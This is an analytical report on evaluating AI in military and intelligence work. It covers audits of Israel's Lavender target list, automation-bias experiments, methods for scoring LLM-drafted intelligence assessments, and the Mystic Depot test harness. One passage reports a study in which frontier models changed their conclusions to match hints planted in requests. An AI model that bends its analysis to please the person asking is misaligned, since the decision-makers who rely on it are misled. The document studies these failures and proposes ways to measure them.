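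The 20-second claim is also disputed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note in passing that the early reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If they are right, the weakness was the policy on acceptable error, and more careful reviewers would have changed little.

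Later work has added more testimony than measurement. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In 2026 the Guardian produced *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor with 24 anonymous Israeli witnesses. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the filmmakers did not ask the military to respond before release, and that the witnesses speak about different subjects, so their number does not corroborate any single claim. According to Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film*, the Guardian replied that its checks included leaked classified documents and interviews with more than 100 sources over three years. No public account includes the sample's records or scoring rules. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in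 Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

### What a sample of 300 can establish

If the officers' account is accurate, the test had one merit, because the staff sampled the software's output at random during the war. This avoids many of the doubts about whether stored test data resemble the data in use.

The article gives the sample size only as "several hundred". If it was 300 people and the checkers confirmed 270, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy rate runs from about 86% to 93%. In a list of 37,000, a 10% error rate means 3,700 people wrongly flagged, with an interval of roughly 2,500 to 5,200. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that nobody has independently audited the error rate.

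The 90% figure is a precision. It doesn't measure how many militants the software missed, because the staff sampled only people it had selected. It also doesn't show how low the false-alarm rate must have been. If Lavender scored two million people and wrongly flagged 3,700, that was fewer than one in 500. The launcher detector also had a low false-alarm rate but many false alerts.

The checkers may have been wrong too. They must have relied on intelligence, perhaps including the same intercepted calls and phone records as the software. Where those records mislead both, the checker confirms a mistake and the test counts it as a success. If checkers wrongly confirmed one in three of the bad entries, the 10% error rate they found would be two-thirds of the true rate, which would be 15%, or 5,550 people in the full list.

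The check also depends on what counts as a correct answer. The lists were supposed to contain members of armed wings, but the staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and ministries. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have marked a flagged civil defence worker as correct. In a sounder audit, auditors would write down the definition first and give each file to two checkers who work separately. They could then settle some cases with evidence the software never had, such as captured membership records.

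**Errors may concentrate in particular groups.** The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that an operative once owned. Here is an invented breakdown of the 300:

| Main reason for the high score | People checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of evidence | 240 | 12 | 5% |
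| Contacts of one phone | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| All | 300 | 30 | 10% |

In the full list the second group would contain 7,400 people, 2,220 of them wrongly flagged. An army that knew this could investigate that group properly. But with only 60 of its members checked, the interval for the group's error rate is wide, from about 19% to 43%, so the audit would need to sample it more heavily.

**The list changed after the test.** B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. Suppose a strict threshold selects 20,000 people, 90% of them correctly, and lowering it adds 17,000 people with weaker evidence, 60% of them correctly. Errors rise from 2,000 to 8,800, almost 24% of the combined list, but a sample taken at the strict threshold still shows 10%. No public account gives the threshold at which the staff drew their sample, so it is unclear whether 3,700 is the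 right starting estimate. Auditors could avoid the problem by sampling each band of scores separately and publishing the error rate for each.

People's behaviour changed too. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* observes that in a devastated territory, someone who changes phones or moves repeatedly may just be trying to survive. Behaviour that distinguished some militants before the war would then be common in much of the population, and a sample from the second week could not show what happened by the sixth week.

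**Accuracy does not measure harm to people nearby.** Two of the officers said that the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior operative. The military denies that its rules set automatic thresholds. Whatever the rule was, a strike on a correctly identified man at home can kill his family, and the audit would still count his entry as a success. Even an error-free list could therefore lead to many civilian deaths. The people deciding whether 90% was enough needed estimates of the harm from each strike and the harm a missed militant might do, which the sample could not provide.

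They also needed to know what Lavender was replacing. Officers had previously built a case against each person by cross-checking evidence, which took far longer and surely led to mistakes too. *Measuring Reliability*, an undated guidance card written with the British defence ministry's science laboratory, advises that an AI system must perform at least as reliably as the people or methods it replaces. The public accounts give no error rate for the older Israeli process, so there is no way to tell whether 90% was better or worse.

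### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The military's main assurance is that an analyst examines every target. How much this helps depends on how often analysts notice a wrong entry. Psychologists have found a reason to doubt that they will do so reliably, which is that people tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. This is called automation bias. People also sometimes reject good advice because it comes from a machine, an opposite tendency called algorithm aversion.

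Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both in an experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation was wrong about half the time, at random.

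Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds that allowed it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so this mistake was impossible. The estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public if we count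 only the rounds with wrong advice and adjust for differences between the groups.

The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They had scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the public, which is close to guessing when there are only two answers. The public therefore had more reason to take advice. The comparison still favours the cadets after adjusting for practice scores, but the two surveys were three years apart, so it cannot show that military training made the difference.

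Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The number of rounds they counted matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which people already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

Neither experiment is much like reviewing a target list. An aircraft's tail is visible in the picture, while membership of an armed group has to be inferred from records that may be misleading. The cadets answered ten questions for a small course credit, rather than reviewing dozens of cases a day under pressure to produce more. The advice was also wrong far more often than Lavender reportedly was. That probably made participants more alert, since a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors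 when an aid is consistently accurate. B.'s account fits that pattern, since he described checks being cut back as the software proved accurate.

### Measuring the reviewer

A force that relies on human review can measure how well that review works by planting entries it knows are wrong among the real ones. Reviewers know this happens but cannot tell which entries are planted. Testers record the share of wrong entries that reviewers reject and the share of correct entries that they reject. The second rate matters because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The test should run on a copy of the list, or behind a barrier that stops planted names from reaching a strike planner.

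Planted errors have to be about as common as real ones. If half the entries were wrong, reviewers would soon become suspicious and catch more errors than they do at work. At a realistic error rate of 10%, a test with 100 wrong entries needs 1,000 entries, which take less than six hours to review at 20 seconds each and 333 hours at 20 minutes each. Testers can divide the work among many reviewers and assign the time limits at random.

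Let e be the share of wrong entries on the machine's list, c the share of those that reviewers catch, and w the share of correct entries that they wrongly reject. The share of wrong entries among those that pass review is:

residual error = e(1 − c) / (e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − w))

With e at 10%, a test might produce results like these (the two middle columns are invented):

| Time per entry | Wrong entries caught | Correct entries rejected | Residual error | Time to review 37,000 |
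|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 10% | 1% | 9.2% | 206 hours |
| 2 minutes | 40% | 3% | 6.4% | 1,233 hours |
| 20 minutes | 70% | 6% | 3.4% | 12,333 hours |

One of the officers defended the short check by saying that in war there is no time to build a case against every target. The last column shows how much time longer checks would take. A hundred officers working ten hours a day would need about 12 days to give every entry 20 minutes. A commander might still reject the longer check, but would have to explain why the smaller error was not worth the delay.

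The check that B. described is easier to assess, because it catches an error only when the person wrongly listed is a woman. If women made up a fifth of the 3,700 wrong entries, a perfect check would remove 740 and leave 2,960 men. It would miss the case he called common, in which an operative gives his phone to a son or brother.

To find out what the machine and the analysts each contribute, testers need to compare the machine alone, analysts working from the raw intelligence without it, and analysts reviewing its list. They need to do this on the same set of people, whose true status they have established separately. (US procurement has begun to require tests of human-machine teams, as the section on Mystic Depot describes.) Analysts with the list could do worse than analysts alone if the list makes them careless, or worse than the machine alone if they mostly reject its correct entries.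 Both kinds of failure have happened in combat. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the automated Patriot missile system, and an established practice of defaulting to its automated settings, contributed to three deaths. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite failure on the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the ship's correct identification of the plane.

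### When the reviewer and the machine miss the same cases

The result can depend on which errors the testers plant. The simplest method is to insert random civilians, but the civilians the machine wrongly lists are those who look most like militants, and they will often look that way to a reviewer too. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, recommends testing AI systems on a library of the most ambiguous cases they are likely to encounter, such as a convoy of pickup trucks of a kind that both civilians and fighters drive. He works for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in such testing, but his advice is sound and applies equally to the people who review the output.

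Suppose half of the 3,700 wrong entries are namesakes, whom a reviewer can spot by comparing dates of birth, and the other half are men using a phone that once belonged to an operative. Reviewers catch 90% of the namesakes. They catch only 10% of the phone users, because those men's files contain the same misleading call records that the machine used.

If testers plant only namesakes, they will measure a catch rate of 90% and expect 370 errors to survive review. The actual number is 1,850 (185 namesakes and 1,665 phone users), five times as many. If reviewers also reject 4% of the correct entries, about 5.5% of the entries they approve are wrong, compared with the 1.1% predicted from the test.

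A second reviewer who reads the same file helps little. That person would again catch 90% of the remaining namesakes but only 10% of the remaining phone users, leaving about 1,517 errors. A reviewer with a different source, such as a recent recording of the phone's user, could catch many more errors.

Planting errors that an audit has already found would be better than planting random civilians, because the machine really made those errors. But an audit contains only the mistakes its checkers recognised, and they are most likely to have missed people using a phone passed on by someone else. Testers could stage such cases in an exercise. Volunteers would pass phones to relatives on known dates, the machine and the reviewers would work from the resulting records, and the testers would know who was holding each phone.

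## Language models that draft intelligence assessments

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to create its first intelligence report written without human involvement. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) also reports that he expects "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the tools are meant to help analysts draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, while people continue to make the important decisions.

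An intelligence assessment is a written judgement for someone who has to make a decision. Defence Intelligence, part of the British defence ministry, describes its purpose as explaining something that has happened or predicting what might happen next, usually from incomplete information. It is harder to score than a box on an image or a name on a target list, because a single paragraph can mix several kinds of statement. Suppose a language model produces this draft:

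> The 4th Brigade moved two fuel convoys to the border on 3 May. The convoys are probably there for an exercise. The brigade is unlikely to cross the border before 1 July.

The sentence about the convoys reports facts that a tester can check against the source documents. The explanation that the convoys are there for an exercise is an inference, and unless the brigade's orders become available, the tester can only ask experts whether the evidence supports it. The statement about 1 July is a forecast, which the tester can score in July. If the tester gave the whole paragraph a single grade, it would be unclear which of these the model does badly.

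### The standards for human analysts

The present standards grew out of the failures before the Iraq war. National Intelligence University recounts that the October 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons contained unexplained statements of confidence. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted Congress to require evaluations of the agencies' analysis. The resulting rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which applies to all US intelligence agencies. Its current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysis to be objective, timely, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources.

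It also sets nine rules of tradecraft. Among other things, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, consider alternative explanations and say when a judgement has changed. They may not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) traces the British standards to Lord Butler's 2004 review, which found that several key judgements before the Iraq war did not reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence. In response, the government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose office now sets common standards.

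Both countries tie words to ranges of probability:

| US term | US range | British term | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
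| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

US analysts would call an event with a 42% chance "unlikely", while UK analysts would call it a "realistic possibility", so testers need to know which scale a model is using. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) explains that assessments use words because most judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a percentage would make them look too precise. *ICs Struggle to Express* describes a 1976 experiment in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its main product lines.

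Analysts express confidence separately from likelihood. Confidence describes how sound the basis for a judgement is, so someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information, the rigour of the analysis and how quickly the situation is changing.

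Software can easily check whether a draft uses the approved words and keeps likelihood apart from confidence, but checking whether "moderate confidence" accurately describes the sources is much harder because someone has to read them. A US Air Force unit lists verifying a model's compliance with the directive as an open research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*.

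### When the truth is late, secret or unknowable

According to ODNI's directive, readers can assess a judgement's accuracy only "when all necessary information is available". Sometimes it is available quickly. Defence Intelligence tweeted President Putin's invasion plan the week before Russian forces entered Ukraine, and readers soon knew that an invasion had begun. But records of a fuel convoy's purpose might stay in another government's archives for decades, and a leader's intentions may never become clear, perhaps because the leader had not decided what to do.

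A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. If a model forecasts an attack and the neighbouring country reinforces its border in response, the brigade across the border may go home. The forecast then looks wrong, even though the attack might have happened without the warning.

Leaving unresolved judgements out of the score can bias it. Suppose a model makes 80 judgements about public events and gets 90% right, and makes 120 about secret matters and gets 60% right. Its true accuracy is 72%. If the testers can check all the public judgements but only 20 of the secret ones, they will probably find about 84 of 100 correct. Careful testers would also report that 100 judgements remain unresolved, so accuracy over all 200 could be anywhere from 42% to 92%.

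Testers cannot score a judgement such as "tensions may rise", because it is compatible with any outcome. PHIA (2025) asks analysts to make judgements falsifiable by including a hypothesis, a probability word and a timeframe. As soon as a model writes an assessment, testers can count how many of its main judgements contain all three.

### Facts drawn from documents

Testers check facts by splitting a draft into claims and looking for a source passage that supports each one. The sentence about the convoys contains at least five claims: the unit, the number of convoys, their cargo, the destination and the date. If the source reported two convoys "possibly belonging to the 4th Brigade", the draft has turned a possibility into a fact, which a tester who only looked for matching words would miss.

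*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination, or unsupported text. A model's output may be inconsistent with the documents the user supplied or, when the model answers from memory, with its training data. The paper introduces new tests for answers from memory and reviews existing tests for answers from documents.

In one of the new tests, they generated 5,000 short factual questions from Wikipedia pages and put them to 13 models, mostly from 2024, without supplying the pages. Their hallucination rate is the share of answers that were wrong, leaving out the questions a model declined to answer. It ranged from 27% for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest openly available model in the test, to 85% for Qwen2.5-7B, a very small one. The results look different as shares of all the questions:

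| Model | Declined | Wrong | Correct | Wrong when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 43% | 53% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 73% | 13% | 85% |

Llama had the lowest hallucination rate partly because it declined to answer more than half of the questions. GPT-4o gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. As with the two launcher detectors, the better choice for an analyst depends on how much harm each kind of failure does, which here means comparing the harm from a wrong answer with the harm from no answer.

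In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry applied these figures more broadly than the test supports, writing that "frontier models" hallucinate on roughly 27 to 85% of short factual queries and invent answers about nonexistent entities up to 94% of the time. The models behind the 85% and 94% figures have about seven billion parameters and were far from the frontier even in 2024. Bang and colleagues designed the test to generate new questions for every run, so anyone can use it to measure a current model.

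The questions also differ from the work of a drafting tool, which is usually given documents to work from. On a public test of summarising news articles, the same GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% in December 2024, compared with 3.9% for Llama 3.1 405B and 4.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's rates of 45% and 1.5% are not strictly comparable, because the first test counts wrong answers and the second counts unfaithful summaries, but the gap shows that a general "hallucination rate" means little unless the task is specified.

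Intelligence reports are less tidy than news articles. An analyst's sources frequently conflict, and the most valuable report may be one that contradicts what everyone believed. FaithEval, another test that Bang and colleagues reviewed, uses documents that contradict each other, contradict common knowledge or do not contain the answer. When the answer was missing, models often gave a confident wrong one, and when a document contradicted common knowledge, some models answered from common knowledge instead.

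Checking thousands of claims by hand is slow, so testers increasingly give the job to another model. When Bang and colleagues had models write longer answers from memory, they used one model to extract the claims and compare them with Wikipedia passages. On average, the passages supported 71% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers. In the test with short questions, their automated judge correctly determined whether an answer was right in 95.6% of cases, and 97.2% of the answer-key entries they sampled were correct.

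That is good enough to rank models whose error rates differ by tens of percentage points, but not to measure an error rate of 2%. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims in a set of drafts lack support. A checking model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 4% of the sound claims would flag 18 unsupported claims and about 39 sound ones. The apparent error rate would be 5.7%, nearly three times the true rate. People therefore need to review the flagged claims and a random sample of the rest.

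Even a low error rate per claim adds up over a document. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being unsupported, a draft with 40 claims has a 55% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

Source-checking also has limits that a better checker would not remove. A draft can pass by accurately repeating a false report, as a faithful summary of the outdated database entry for the school in Minab would have done. A draft can also pass while omitting the one report that matters. To measure omissions, experts have to list the essential facts in the documents before they see any drafts, and testers then count how many of those facts each draft includes. Assessments also draw on many documents. Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) suggest extending the benchmark in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* to claims that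 span several documents, which would help test whether a model can identify conflicts between sources.

### Inference, and whether graders agree

When no document contains the answer to a question, such as whether convoys are in an area for an exercise, testers usually have experts grade the reasoning without knowing who wrote it. The testers give the model and human analysts the same question and documents, put all the drafts in the same format, and have at least two experts grade each one separately. They should also ask the graders to guess which drafts came from a machine. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has failed, and prejudice for or against machines may have affected the grades.

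The report should state how often the graders agreed, corrected for chance. Suppose two graders each pass 80 of 100 drafts and reach the same verdict on 74. If each had passed 80% at random, they would still have agreed on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A common measure, Cohen's kappa, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

kappa = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19

Perfect agreement would score 1, and agreement no better than chance would score 0. Graders who agree this little are hardly measuring the same thing, so a small difference between a model's score and an analyst's would be meaningless.

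US agencies already have a scale for grading assessments against Directive 203, but van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, questioned whether it is reliable (different graders give similar scores) and valid (the scores reflect the quality of the analysis). *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* examines validity using invented reasoning problems that contain all the information needed to solve them. Because these problems have a known best answer, researchers can check whether good reasoning receives good grades.

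The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) summarises an experiment that used this scale to compare Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with human analysts. The models struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty and distinguish facts from assumptions and judgements. They received their highest ratings for relevance, clear argument and analysis of alternatives.

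Those strengths may be partly superficial. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that generative models create many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that analysts can give these too much weight because the models sound authoritative. A grader can see that a draft lists three alternatives, but needs to know the subject to judge whether any of them is plausible. The weaknesses are more worrying, because a decision-maker who can't tell evidence from assumption can't discount a bad inference.

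Language models have done well in military education. Faculty panels at the US Army War College gave ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 the comprehensive examination for senior officers, and no examiner failed any of them. An earlier panel had given ChatGPT an A-minus in all three categories. Because all four models passed, the pass results don't show which is best, and the grades are hard to compare with those of officers because the examiners knew they were assessing machines. The exam rewards strategic thinking and communication, which are useful to an analyst but differ from the skill of interpreting ambiguous evidence, such as working out what a convoy is doing.

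Models did much worse on a test closer to real work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews CyberThreat-Eval, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues modelled on the daily work of analysts who track hackers. Models judged the relevance of 488 articles, searched for more information starting from 55 web addresses, and drafted reports that attributed attacks and recommended action. Chen and colleagues rejected automatic scores that count the words a draft shares with a reference answer, which barely change if the draft omits the word "not". Analysts instead judged the drafts on accuracy, attribution, appropriate confidence and usefulness.

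No model tested in CyberThreat-Eval reached the quality the analysts needed. Another study in the same review found that GPT-4o outperformed human experts on structured questions about the field. Both results can be true because writing a report on a hacking group takes more than knowing the facts about such groups. CyberThreat-Eval comes from a single organisation that has not fully published its grading criteria, so outsiders would have difficulty reproducing the result. It also tested only models, not agents.

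Experts can disagree about the correct conclusion in a real case, so testers can instead invent data with a known correct conclusion hidden in it. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) describes such an experiment with 14 frontier models. The researchers measured how often each model reached the correct conclusion when the request was neutral, and whether its conclusion changed when the request pushed it in a particular direction. The models that were most accurate on neutral requests were often the most easily swayed.

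A model that shifts its answer to match a hint in the request may break the rule that analysis must be independent of political considerations. Suppose model A is right on 90 of 100 problems after a neutral request and on 65 when the request hints at a wrong answer, while model B scores 80 and 76. A would score higher on an ordinary benchmark, but B would better serve a minister who asks leading questions. An agency could run the same test on its own material by writing three versions of each request, one neutral, one that adds "the minister believes an attack is coming", and one that adds the opposite. The hints contain no evidence, so a reliable model should reach the same conclusion in all three cases.

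### Forecasts and the Brier score

Once the outcome is known, testers can score a forecast without a grader. But they can almost never show that a single forecast was wrong, because an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. They therefore collect many forecasts and measure their calibration as a group.

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For each question, testers take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the difference. The score is the average over all N questions:

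Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose a model gives a probability of 80% on 50 questions, of which 35 come true. Each event that happens contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each that does not contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64:

Brier score = (35 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.64) / 50 = 0.22

Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to each of 50 events, and 35 of them (70%) happen. This suggests that the model is overconfident, but the sample is too small to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 55% to 82%, which includes 80%. With a perfectly calibrated model, 35 or fewer of the events would happen about 6% of the time. If 70 of 100 events had happened, the interval would be 60% to 79%, which just excludes 80%.

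Those calculations assume that the questions are independent, but errors in forecasts about the same war are often correlated. If the 50 questions consist of five about each of ten crises, and the results within a crisis have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is about 23 questions.

The same record would look better if the model had written "likely" every time, because 70% falls within both the American and the British range for that word. Testers should have the model record a percentage for every forecast, even if the finished assessment contains only the word. Otherwise they cannot tell whether "likely" meant 56% or 79%.

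Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Of the 50 events, 35 happened, so a model that answered 70% to every question would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21, but it would not help tell one crisis from another. A second model might assign 90% to 30 of the events, 27 of which happened, and 40% to the other 20, 8 of which happened. It would be equally well calibrated, but its Brier score would be better, at 0.15, because it separates the more likely events from the less likely ones.

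### Do scores on public questions carry over to classified ones?

Public questions about elections, ceasefires and sanctions are plentiful, and outsiders can check the answers. They would be a convenient test for military models if a good score on them showed that a model could forecast from classified material. The argument for this is that both tasks require the same skill of weighing incomplete evidence and turning it into a probability.

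The argument works better for failures than for successes. If a model is badly overconfident about public events, working from secret documents is unlikely to fix that. A success is harder to interpret because it may depend on information that classified questions lack. Public questions often come with extensive news coverage, polls and published forecasts that a model can repeat, while the evidence on a classified question may be only a few reports, including one planted by an adversary.

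The answers to past public questions may also be in the model's training data, in which case the test measures memory. Testers can avoid this by asking only about events that have not yet happened, but they then have to wait for the results.

The scores themselves also do not transfer between sets of questions. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who knows nothing except that figure can answer 5% every time and score 0.0475. On a set where half of the events happen, the same strategy scores 0.25. A model with a score of 0.10 is therefore worse than useless on the first set and impressive on the second. A fairer measure compares the model with a reference, such as the base rate or human analysts, on the same questions:

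skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / reference Brier score)

A positive skill score means the model beat the reference. But a model that beats forecasters from the general public may not beat analysts who have spent years on one country and know which sources tend to exaggerate.

Results on other tasks also give reason to doubt that scores carry over. GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 45% on one task and 1.5% on another, and models that knew the facts about hacking still could not write an adequate report. An agency could reasonably use public forecasting scores to reject weak models before a more expensive test, but it would need its own results before relying on one that scored well.

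An intelligence agency could test a model on old questions from its archives whose outcomes never became public. Testers would give the model only the documents that existed on the day of the original assessment and compare its probabilities with the analysts'. Because the outcomes are secret, the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Testers would have to convert the analysts' probability words into numbers, such as the middle of each word's range, which puts the analysts at a slight disadvantage. The agency could also run the model alongside its analysts on current questions and withhold the model's forecasts from decision-makers, so that the forecasts don't change the outcomes.

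### What British officials wanted to know

Even good test results have to be communicated to the person making the decision. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for the government, and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned a study by Hughes and colleagues for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers asked when decision-makers need to be told that AI contributed to an assessment, how to explain AI's limits to them, and what training and oversight this would require.

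Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional threat to an election. The officials received assessments that supposedly drew on a machine-learning classifier, whose outputs the researchers had made up.

The officials scrutinised these findings much more than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify events than to determine causes, and thought its findings could justify further investigation but not high-stakes action on their own. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose workings nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from other sources. A minority asked for technical detail about the model's training and past use. Those with technical knowledge led the conversation,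 which excluded others from parts of it. "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision," one participant said.

Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the information in stages. An analyst would start with technical measures, such as error rates at different thresholds, and reduce them to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. These would become a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would help the analyst choose the probability word and confidence rating in the final assessment.

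A minister does not need a table of error rates, but a single rating can leave out important information. It cannot show whether a model tends to miss threats or raise false alarms, or whether it is good at extracting facts but poor at forecasting. Using one rating to choose both the probability word and the confidence level also risks counting the same weakness twice, even though the standards carefully distinguish the two.

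The recommendations would preserve some of the detail. Hughes and colleagues want every assessment to be understandable to non-technical readers, with more information about the system available on request. PHIA would write guidance with standard terms for AI's limitations and a threshold for mentioning its use. Analysts and decision-makers would receive training, and experts would offer short, optional briefings just before important decisions. A formal programme would accredit AI systems against minimum requirements. It would also accredit the process each organisation uses to test a system for a particular problem.

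The exercise is better evidence about what officials find reassuring than about what improves their decisions. It had only 16 participants, who knew researchers were watching them, and there was no correct decision to score them against. It also used a classifier, and a fluent draft from a language model might arouse less suspicion, particularly if it reads like every other assessment. A follow-up could plant errors in some of the drafts, as in the tests of target-list reviewers, and vary the technical information officials receive.

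Hughes and colleagues found no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for AI systems across the British government. The standards and the guidance on uncertainty that PHIA published in March 2025 do not mention AI, and neither does Directive 203. In 2024 the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, called for an update to the directive that specifies who owns the analysis when a machine helped write it.

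## Mystic Depot, a common test harness for defence and intelligence agencies

An agency would soon need software to run the tests in the last section on every new language model. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, and ODNI asked companies to supply such software under a programme called Mystic Depot. The programme has two parts. One is an evaluation harness, which is software that connects a model to tests, runs them in a controlled environment and reports the scores. The other is a method for writing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, the two agencies intend to use the harness across many programmes and for any vendor's AI systems.

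The Pentagon had previously bought test tools piecemeal. In 2022 the JAIC, then its central AI office, arranged purchase agreements with 79 vendors so that units could order AI testing quickly. By October 2023 MITRE (2023), a non-profit that does research for the government, was listing a student project on the test tools of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a later Pentagon effort. A pilot with Scale AI to develop defence benchmarks followed in February 2024. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, an undated policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, calls such pilots too ad hoc and narrow, and criticises them for being led by vendors. Separate efforts have continued. In January 2026 Striveworks, a software company, announced that the Army had chosen it to standardise testing of the Army's models. Two months later the GSA,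 which buys goods and services for the federal government, began working with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on tests for civilian agencies.

A shared harness is most useful when models change often, and the Pentagon now wants new models in use within thirty days of release, a rule that a later section examines. Suppliers can change too. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration to other companies' models. A unit whose analysts had learned where Claude tends to go wrong would have to start again with the replacement, which would also need its own testing. With a common harness, testers could give both models the same tasks and show the unit what had changed.

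Companies had until 24 March to respond. Under the Defense Innovation Unit's rules, they start with a short brief, then make a pitch, and write a full proposal only if invited. The unit's *Work With Us* guide says that awards often follow within 60 to 90 days, which would have been by late June. As of early October 2026, neither agency appears to have announced a winner or published any part of the harness. The rest of this section therefore describes what the agencies asked for and what it would take to make the harness work.

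### The parts of the harness

Vendors' models accept requests in different formats, so a model interface has to translate each task into the form each model expects and convert the answer back. The way it does this can decide the result. If the interface cuts every document to 50 pages because one model can't read more, a rival that could have read all 80 pages of a longer document loses its advantage. If each vendor may write its own instructions to the model, the test partly measures how well vendors write instructions. The agencies want "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", as Peck reported in Military Times, but neither arrangement is quite neutral. Testers could use both a standard set-up, to compare models, and each vendor's preferred set-up, to see what performance users would probably get.

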